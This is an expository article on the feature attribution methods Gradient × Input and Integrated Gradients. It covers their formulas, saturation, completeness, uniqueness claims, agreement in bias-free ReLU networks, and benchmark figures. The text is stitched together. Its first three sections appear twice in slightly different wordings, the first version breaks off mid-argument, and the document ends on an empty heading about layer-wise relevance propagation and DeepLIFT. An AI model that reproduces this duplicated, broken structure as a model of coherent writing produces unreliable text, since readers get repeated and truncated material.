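# Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients: what benchmarks show about their use as default attribution methods

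## What is a feature attribution?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of an input to a machine-learning model. Each score estimates how much that part contributed to one particular output. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review, or the fields of a loan application, such as income and age. People use the scores to debug models, to check whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore, and sometimes to look for unnoticed patterns in data. Researchers also apply the same methods to the internal components of a network to find out which of them produced an output.

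There are dozens of methods for computing such scores. Two of the simplest are Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Gradient × Input, which dates from 2016, multiplies each feature's value by the output's derivative with respect to that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages these derivatives along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between that feature's values in the two inputs. Many people still use these two methods first, and researchers with a new method usually have to show that it beats them.

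### Networks, scores and gradients

A trained neural network can be treated as a function that takes in numbers, called features, and outputs one number for each possible answer. In a classifier, the raw number for a class is its logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

An attribution explains one of these numbers at a time, so one must be chosen. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, uses the logit of the class of interest. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define Integrated Gradients for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The choice matters because the derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When the network gives a class a probability close to 1, the gradients of that probability are therefore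 tiny, even if the logit is still sensitive to the input.

The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the derivative is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Together, the derivatives give the best linear approximation to the network near this input, but further away the approximation can be arbitrarily bad. For example, the output may have risen steeply with a feature and then levelled off, so the derivative is near zero even though the feature matters a good deal. This is usually called saturation, and much of the case for Integrated Gradients depends on it.

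Gradients are also quick to compute. Networks are trained using gradients, so every deep-learning library can already compute them with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features at once, even for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input numbers.

### Features in tables, images and text

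In a table, the features are the columns. In an image, each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a gradient method produces three scores per pixel. To get one score per pixel, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan combine the three across the colour channels, while an earlier method takes the largest absolute value. The result is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, which is why many papers speak of "saliency maps".

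For many years the standard image model was the convolutional network. It slides small grids of learned weights across the image, applying the same edge or texture detector at every position, and later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a convolution is equivalent to a matrix multiplication. The network is therefore a stack of linear steps with simple nonlinear functions in between, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

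Text needs an extra step because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so nobody can take a derivative with respect to it. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up each token's embedding vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Gradient methods take derivatives with respect to these numbers. This gives hundreds or thousands of scores for a single token such as "good", and the user must combine them into one by adding them, averaging them or taking the length of the vector they form. The definitions of the two methods don't specify this rule, called the aggregation.

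Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token and update all of them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, using weights that the network computes from the vectors. A small network then processes each vector separately. The LSTM, an older design that appears in many early benchmarks, reads the tokens one after another and keeps a running memory. A text classifier such as BERT, a transformer from 2018, outputs one logit per label. A generative model outputs one logit for every token in its vocabulary, each a candidate to come next, and an attribution explains the logit of one candidate.

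### Three questions

Someone who asks which features mattered may mean any of three things, and scores that are right for one can be quite wrong for another.

A feature attribution can measure local sensitivity, which is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, or contribution, which is how much the feature accounts for the output compared with some alternative. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a toy model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums she put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so her next dollar should go into the second investment, however much she has already invested. But if she put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of her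 final 115,000 came from the first and only 10,000 from the second. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

The second ranking depends on an unstated alternative, in which she invests nothing. Suppose instead that she would otherwise have put 95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second. The first then accounts for 5,250 of the difference and the second for 10,000, so the second ranks higher again. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan think people generally assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. In a linear model, fixing the alternative determines the attributions. Each feature contributes its coefficient times the difference between its actual and alternative values, a definition that *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls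 canonical.

Networks are not linear, so fixing the alternative doesn't settle how much each feature contributed. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 when the input changes from the alternative (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line between those points. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, give each variable half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues make the more general point that one number per feature is too little to record how features interact. So nobody can check a method against the true contributions for an arbitrary network, which is a large part of why benchmarks in this field are hard to build.

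The third thing a person may want to know is about the world, namely which features carry information about the label. A contribution score doesn't settle this. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. The label y is either 1 or −1. The first measurement is the label plus some noise, x₁ = y + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model given only x₂ would do no better than chance, yet the ideal model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and recovers the label exactly. If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, the model receives 4 and 3 and outputs 1. Gradient × Input scores the two features 4 and −3, as does Integrated Gradients if its reference input is zero, so x₂ gets a score three times the size of the output despite having no relation to the label.

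Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a more realistic example, a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model will use age to interpret the reading, and the attribution method will give age a score. They consider this a serious defect. A radiologist who sees high scores on tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a good model, and a scientist may spend a year studying the wrong gene.

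Attributing output to x₂ does not seem to be a defect if the question is about contribution to the output, because the model does subtract x₂. Haufe and colleagues reply that in an example of the same kind, the model's output is statistically independent of x₂, so it is unclear what "using" the feature means. I think the puzzle comes from confusing two kinds of change.

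## What is a feature attribution?

A feature attribution is a set of scores that estimate how much each part of a machine-learning model's input contributed to a particular output. The parts are pixels if the model labels a photograph "fireboat", words if it labels a film review "negative", and fields such as income and age if it turns down a loan application. People use the scores to debug models, to check whether a classifier relies on something it should ignore, and sometimes to look for unnoticed patterns in data. Researchers also apply the same calculations to a network's internal components to find out which of them produced an output.

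There are dozens of methods for computing such scores, and two of the simplest are Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. Gradient × Input, which dates from 2016, multiplies each feature's value by the output's derivative with respect to that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages this derivative along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's values in the two inputs. Many people still use these two methods first, and researchers with a new method usually have to show that it beats them.

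### Networks, scores and gradients

A trained neural network can be treated as a function that takes in numbers, called features, and outputs one number for each possible answer. In a classifier, the raw number for a class is its logit, and a final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

An attribution explains one of these numbers at a time, so the user has to choose one. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of the class of interest. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The choice matters because the derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. When a network gives a class a probability very close to 1, the gradients of that probability are therefore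 tiny, even if the logit is still sensitive to the input.

The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, if the derivative is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Together the derivatives give the best linear approximation to the network near this input, but the approximation can be arbitrarily bad further away. An output may rise steeply with a feature and then level off, so that the derivative is near zero even though the feature matters a good deal. This is called saturation, and much of the case for Integrated Gradients is based on it.

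Gradients also take little compute. Networks learn by using gradients, so every deep-learning library can already compute them with backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the output through the layers. One backward pass yields the derivatives for all the features at once, which for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels means 150,528 derivatives.

### Features in tables, images and text

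In a table, the features are the columns. An image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a gradient method produces three scores per pixel. The user then has to merge these into one score, for instance by adding them up or keeping the largest absolute value. The result is usually shown as a heatmap over the image, which is why many papers call it a "saliency map".

For many years the standard image model was the convolutional network. It slides small grids of learned weights across the picture, so the same detector for an edge or a texture operates at every position, and later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a convolution is essentially a matrix multiplication. The network is therefore a stack of linear steps with simple nonlinear functions in between,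 most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Gradient methods need an extra step to give each token in a text a single score. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up each token's embedding vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so nobody can take a derivative with respect to it. Gradient methods instead score each number in the embedding vector. The user then combines a token's scores into one by adding them, averaging them or taking the length of the vector they form. The definitions of the two methods don't specify which aggregation rule to use.

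Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token and update all the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, using weights that the model computes from the vectors. A small network then processes each vector separately. (The LSTM, an older design used in many early benchmarks, reads the tokens in order and carries a running memory.) A text classifier built on BERT, a transformer from 2018, gives one logit per label. A generative model gives one logit for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, and an attribution explains the logit of one candidate.

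### Three questions

The question of which features mattered can mean three different things, and scores that correctly answer one can be quite wrong for another.

A feature attribution can measure local sensitivity, which is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, or contribution, which is how much of the output came from that feature compared with some alternative. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a toy model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums she put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment, however much she has already invested. But if she put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000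 of her final 115,000 dollars came from the first and only 10,000 from the second. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

The ranking by contribution assumes that she would otherwise have invested nothing. Suppose instead that she would have put 95,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second. Then the first accounts for 5,250 of the difference and the second for 10,000, so the order reverses again. Sundararajan and colleagues think people generally assign blame this way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Once the alternative is chosen, each feature in a linear model contributes its coefficient times the difference between its actual and alternative values, and *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats the linear case as having a canonical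 definition.

Networks are nonlinear, so choosing an alternative input is not enough to determine each feature's contribution. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 when the input changes from the alternative (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all the way along the straight line between those points. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues argue more generally that one number per feature is too little to record how features interact. There is therefore no agreed set of true contributions for an arbitrary network to test a method against, which is a large part of why benchmarks in this field are hard to build.

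The third thing a person may want to know is a fact about the world, namely which features carry information about the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example that a contribution score does not settle this. The label y is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the label plus some noise, x₁ = y + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. A model that saw only x₂ would do no better than chance, but the model x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and recovers the label exactly. If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, the model receives 4 and 3 and outputs 1. Gradient × Input gives x₁ a score of 4 and gives x₂, which has no relation to the label, a score of −3, three times the size of the output. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores if its reference input is zero.

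Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a more realistic example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to interpret the reading, and age will get a nonzero score. They consider this a serious defect because a radiologist who sees high scores on tissue unrelated to cancer may dismiss a good model, and a scientist may look for a genetic link that doesn't exist.

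This doesn't seem to be a defect if the question was about contribution to the output, because the model does subtract x₂. Haufe and colleagues reply that in a similar example the model's output is statistically independent of x₂, so it is unclear what "using" the feature means. Distinguishing two kinds of change resolves most of the puzzle. When the noise itself changes, both measurements shift together and the output stays the same. Gradients instead measure the effect of editing x₂ alone in the spreadsheet, which moves the output one for one.

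Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that both kinds of answer are useful. They compared two versions of Shapley values, one that credits only features the model uses and one that also spreads credit to features correlated with them. The first version was far better at identifying changes that would lower loan applicants' default risk as computed by a lending model. The second was better at recovering the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that the experimenters had used to simulate patients' responses to a drug. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients belong with the first version because they use only the network and the input, plus a reference input for Integrated Gradients, and ignore how features vary together in the data. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero in the analysis by Wilming and colleagues all used statistics of the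 training data. A benchmark that scores the two gradient methods against what people consider relevant to the label is therefore, at least in part, testing them on the third question, although they were built to answer the second.

### The rival methods

Nine other approaches are often compared with Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The compute requirements below are for one input and come partly from the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, an open-source attribution library.

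| Method | How it scores a feature | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The derivative of the output with respect to the feature, often without its sign | One forward, one backward |
| SmoothGrad | The average of the gradient over many copies of the input with added noise | One forward and one backward per copy, typically 50 copies |
| Guided Backpropagation | A gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU on the way back | One forward, one backward |
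| Occlusion | The change in output when a grey patch or a zero replaces the feature | One forward per feature or patch |
| Shapley values and SHAP | The feature's average effect on the output over every order in which features could join; SHAP is a family of approximations | One forward per subset of features if exact, fewer with sampling |
| LIME | The feature's weight in a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the network on altered copies of the input | One forward per copy |
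| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | A share of the output score, which fixed rules pass back layer by layer | One forward, one backward |
| DeepLIFT | A share of the difference from the output at a reference input, passed back in a similar way | One forward, one backward, and one forward for the reference |
| Grad-CAM | A coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, with each channel weighted by its average gradient | One forward, one backward to that layer |

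### Baselines and defaults

The word "baseline" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. For Sundararajan and colleagues, it is an input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding vector of zeros. In ordinary research usage, it is the method that a new method has to beat. "Reference input" is a clearer name for the first meaning. "Default method" will do for the second, meaning the method people use and compare against when they have no special reason to choose another.

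Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients probably became defaults because they are practical to compute and work with many architectures. Captum lists Gradient × Input as applicable to any differentiable model, requiring one forward and one backward pass and no reference input. Integrated Gradients takes more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 gradient evaluations enough in most cases and used up to 1,000 for a translation system, but that number need not grow with the number of features. It does grow for methods that remove features one at a time, and in 2017 Ancona and colleagues reported that one of them could take up to hours for a single image. Several other fast methods work only with particular architectures. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer and Guided Backpropagation needs ReLUs, whereas a user can move Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients from an image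 network to a transformer without modifying the model.

None of this shows whether the scores are right. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone who picks a method out of habit is therefore largely deciding which features will rank highest. In research, a weak default also makes every new method look like progress. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are worth trying first because they take little compute and apply widely. Before trusting their scores or making them the standard for everyone else, one would want benchmark evidence that the scores hold up against the alternatives on different kinds of data and models.

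## How do Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients work, and when do they agree?

Gradient × Input uses only the gradient at the actual input, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual input. The two methods always rank features identically for one class of networks, but their scores can be very different for ordinary image networks.

### Gradient × Input

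Let F(x) be the output to explain, such as the logit of one class, and let x₁ to xₙ be the features. Gradient × Input gives feature i the score

xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This estimates how far the output would fall if someone set the feature to zero. The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as a straight line near the input. Setting feature i to zero changes its value by −xᵢ, so

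F(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ F(x) − xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

and therefore F(x) − F(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ. Occlusion measures the left-hand side directly, one feature at a time. Gradient × Input estimates it for all the features with a single backward pass. The estimate is exact if the output is a straight-line function of xᵢ between zero and its actual value. Otherwise the error can be of any size.

Gradient × Input therefore implicitly uses zero as its reference input, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Someone who prefers another reference input x′ can multiply the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead.

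Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) used an early form of Gradient × Input in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* to pick out the most informative sentences in film reviews. They represented each word as a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, then took the derivative with respect to that 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the dot product of the word's embedding vector and the gradient at that vector, which is Gradient × Input summed over the embedding. They used the absolute value, and they differentiated the training loss for a deliberately wrong label instead of a logit. They scored whole sentences in the same way. A separate classifier given only the top-scoring fifth of each review's sentences was right 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% for full reviews and 73.20% for randomly chosen sentences.

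The usual form of Gradient × Input appears in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT. They observed that multiplying the gradient by the image made saliency maps look much better, gave the Taylor argument for doing so, and then compared DeepLIFT against the resulting method.

Better-looking maps may not be better attributions. Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the image that the gradient is multiplied by. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gives an example using handwritten digits on a black background. The background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network does with them, and the heatmap looks crisp. As the experimenters added more random noise to the images, the heatmap got worse, while the plain gradient stayed fairly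 stable.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input x′ that the user chooses, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. A number α between 0 and 1 records how far along the line a point is, so the point is x′ + α(x − x′). Feature i gets the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average of the derivative along the line. A computer approximates it with m evenly spaced points:

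IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

If m is 1 and the reference input is zero, the only point in the sum is the actual input, and the formula becomes Gradient × Input. Gradient × Input is therefore the coarsest approximation to Integrated Gradients from zero that this sum can give.

Occlusion, which measures the effect of setting one feature to zero, fits the same pattern. Ancona and colleagues show that this effect equals the feature's value times the output's average derivative with respect to that feature, as it alone moves from zero to its actual value and the others stay at theirs. In Integrated Gradients, all the features move together.

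The small functions below show how much this matters. Each row uses zero as the reference input and lists x₁ before x₂ when there are two features.

| Function and input | Output | Occlusion | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) | 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| ReLU(x − 10) at 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

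The function min(x, 1) is the standard example of saturation, and Sundararajan and colleagues write it as a tiny network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so Gradient × Input gives 0, even though setting x to 0 would drop the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along the line from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1.

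Saturation is a bigger problem when features are redundant, as in the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper. A film review with two damning sentences might behave like this, since either sentence alone would make it negative. When both features equal 1, removing one leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each feature zero. Gradient × Input also gives each zero, because the gradient at that point is zero. Integrated Gradients changes both features together, along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Halfway along, the sum reaches 1 and the derivatives drop from 1 to 0, so each feature gets 0.5.

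For the product x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2. Gradient × Input gives 2 × 3 = 6 to x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 to x₂. Each score correctly estimates how much the output falls when that factor alone is set to zero, since the product becomes zero either way. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output. For Integrated Gradients, the derivatives at the point α(2, 3) are 3α and 2α, which average 1.5 and 1 as α goes from 0 to 1. The scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the output, 6.

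Gradient × Input can also give a feature far too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs 0 until x exceeds 10. The score is 0 when x is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when x is just above it, although the output has hardly changed. The score leaves out the bias's contribution of −10, which a heatmap doesn't show either because the bias is not a feature. For an input of 11 and a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 only over the last eleventh of the path, so Integrated Gradients gives 11 × 1/11 = 1, which equals the output.

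### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues listed axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them. They didn't try to show by experiment that their method was better, because in every test they could think of, a bad result could have come from the attribution method, the model, or unnatural inputs that the test had created.

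Under the sensitivity axiom, a feature must get a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs between the input and the reference input and the network gives the two inputs different outputs. Gradient × Input violates this axiom for min(x, 1) at x = 2, where the gradient is zero.

Another is implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they must also get the same attributions, however they compute that output. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both satisfy this because a derivative depends only on the function. DeepLIFT does not, because it works backwards through the layers with average slopes in place of derivatives, and the chain rule fails for average slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

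ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These are the same function, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With zero as the reference input, DeepLIFT's standard rule gives x₁ and x₂ the scores 1.5 and −0.5 in the network on the left, but 2 and −1 in the one on the right. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Gradient × Input gives 3 and −1 in both, so it is consistent, but its scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

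Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the reference input. The proof for Integrated Gradients takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the network's output at each point on the line. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

We then integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Each term on the right side becomes the Integrated Gradients score of one feature, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

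A ReLU network has kinks where it has no derivative. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the kinks take up no volume in the input space, but the line that Integrated Gradients integrates along takes up no volume either, so in principle it could run along a kink. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a rigorous proof under conditions that suit common deep networks.

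Completeness is useful when the output is a quantity people care about. If a network computes an insurance premium, the scores are in dollars and add up to the difference from the reference premium. For Integrated Gradients, completeness also guarantees sensitivity. A feature with the same value in the input and the reference gets a score of zero, so if only one feature differs, it must receive the whole change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) caution in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this argument doesn't work for attribution methods in general, because some give nonzero scores to features that haven't changed.

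However, completeness is quite a weak requirement, and a correct total is little evidence that the individual scores are right. Completeness is only one equation, even when there are thousands of features, and almost any set of scores can be multiplied by a constant to give the right total. Shapley values also have the right total, yet they divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently from Integrated Gradients.

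### Is Integrated Gradients the only method with these properties?

The original paper also made the stronger claim that Integrated Gradients is essentially the only reasonable choice. The claim is false as stated, but later work has repaired much of it.

The argument concerned path methods, which generalise Integrated Gradients by allowing any path from the reference input to the actual input, not just a straight line. It used two further axioms. Linearity requires that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy these two axioms together with completeness and implementation invariance. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features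 equally.

The claim about path methods came from economist Eric Friedman's theorem on dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. It assumes that more demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall when a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and methods that the theorem rules out become possible.

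For example, a path for the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) could go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). The loop adds −1 to the score of x₁ and 1 to the score of x₂, and the straight part adds 0.5 to each. The final scores of −0.5 and 1.5 sum to the output of 1, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in this range, which cannot happen with an average of paths that only move towards the input.

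Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their reference values to their actual ones. They then prove that the only remaining methods are averages over paths that never turn back. Their proof covers smooth networks and extends to ReLU networks as long as almost all the paths avoid running along kinks. The same problem with Friedman's theorem affected two later uniqueness claims from 2020, and adding the axiom also repairs those.

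Even the repaired theorem doesn't single out Integrated Gradients, because Shapley values are also an average over paths that never turn back. In those paths the features change one at a time, and every order counts equally. Symmetry doesn't single out Integrated Gradients either. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* constructs another path method that treats interchangeable features equally, though the construction is artificial and the paper still recommends straight lines as the simplest choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. One set consists of linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity.

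Integrated Gradients still satisfies every axiom in the original paper, but these corrections weaken the argument for using it instead of every other method. For someone who doesn't care strongly about symmetric monotonicity, the theorems give no reason to prefer it to Shapley values. The remaining reason is that it requires much less computation.

### When the two methods give the same ranking

In the product example, Gradient × Input gave scores of 6 and 6, exactly twice the 3 and 3 from Integrated Gradients. This factor of two follows from a general rule.

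A function is positively homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number α multiplies its output by αᵏ, so that F(αx) = αᵏF(x). The product x₁·x₂ has degree 2, because doubling both factors quadruples the result. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ and dividing by α shows how the gradient changes along the line from zero:

∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

where the left side means the derivative of F at the point αx. The gradient at every point on the line is thus the gradient at the actual input times a number that is the same for all features. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, provided that k is greater than 0. With zero as the reference input, this gives

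IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Integrated Gradients is then Gradient × Input divided by k. Both methods give the features the same ranking and signs, so any test that uses only the order of the features will give both the same result. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this for k of at least 1, and the derivation works for any positive k. The result also agrees with a theorem of Euler's, by which the Gradient × Input scores xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ of such a function add up to k·F(x) rather than F(x). This is why the scores for the product summed to 12.

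The most important case is k = 1, because it includes ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive α multiplies every weighted sum by α. ReLU preserves this scaling, since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), and so do max pooling and average pooling, which summarise neighbouring values by their maximum or mean. The output is therefore multiplied by α as well. Every ReLU that is on at the actual input is also on all along the line from zero, so the gradient is constant along that line and its average equals the gradient at the input. In these networks, Gradient × Input therefore satisfies completeness too.

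The two methods can disagree when a network has bias terms inside its nonlinear functions. With these biases, a ReLU can switch on or off partway along the line from the baseline to the input, as in min(x, 1) and ReLU(x − 10). A constant added to the final output doesn't affect whether the methods agree, because it doesn't change any gradient.

Hesse and colleagues measured how much bias terms matter on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained three convolutional networks as usual, then again without bias terms, and compared Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

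| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The difference is the mean absolute relative difference between the two sets of scores, and top-5 accuracy is how often the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Without biases, the remaining difference is numerical error in the integral. With biases, the methods disagree strongly, so a Gradient × Input map, though faster to compute, may not resemble the Integrated Gradients map of an ordinary ReLU network.

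Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points here. Hesse and colleagues recommend it as a way to compute Integrated Gradients with a single gradient, but they advise checking the effect on accuracy for each new model. A network without biases must output zero when its input is zero, which may not suit the task. The shortcut also works only for a zero reference input, and only if the attribution explains a logit, because softmax probabilities are not homogeneous. Removing the biases is not enough for LSTMs and transformers, because they contain other operations that break homogeneity, such as the normalisation layers in transformers.

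Even when the two methods agree, their scores can jump after a small change in the input. They agree on ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has no bias. At (1, 0.99) the function outputs 0.01, and both methods give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −0.99. At (1, 1.01) it outputs 0, and both methods give both features a score of zero. The scores change by about 1, although the input and output barely change. This is consistent with a theorem by Lundstrom and colleagues, which shows that Integrated Gradients can be extremely sensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max functions. Averaging along a line removed the jump in ReLU(x − 10), but it can't help when the whole line lies on one side of a kink.

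### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

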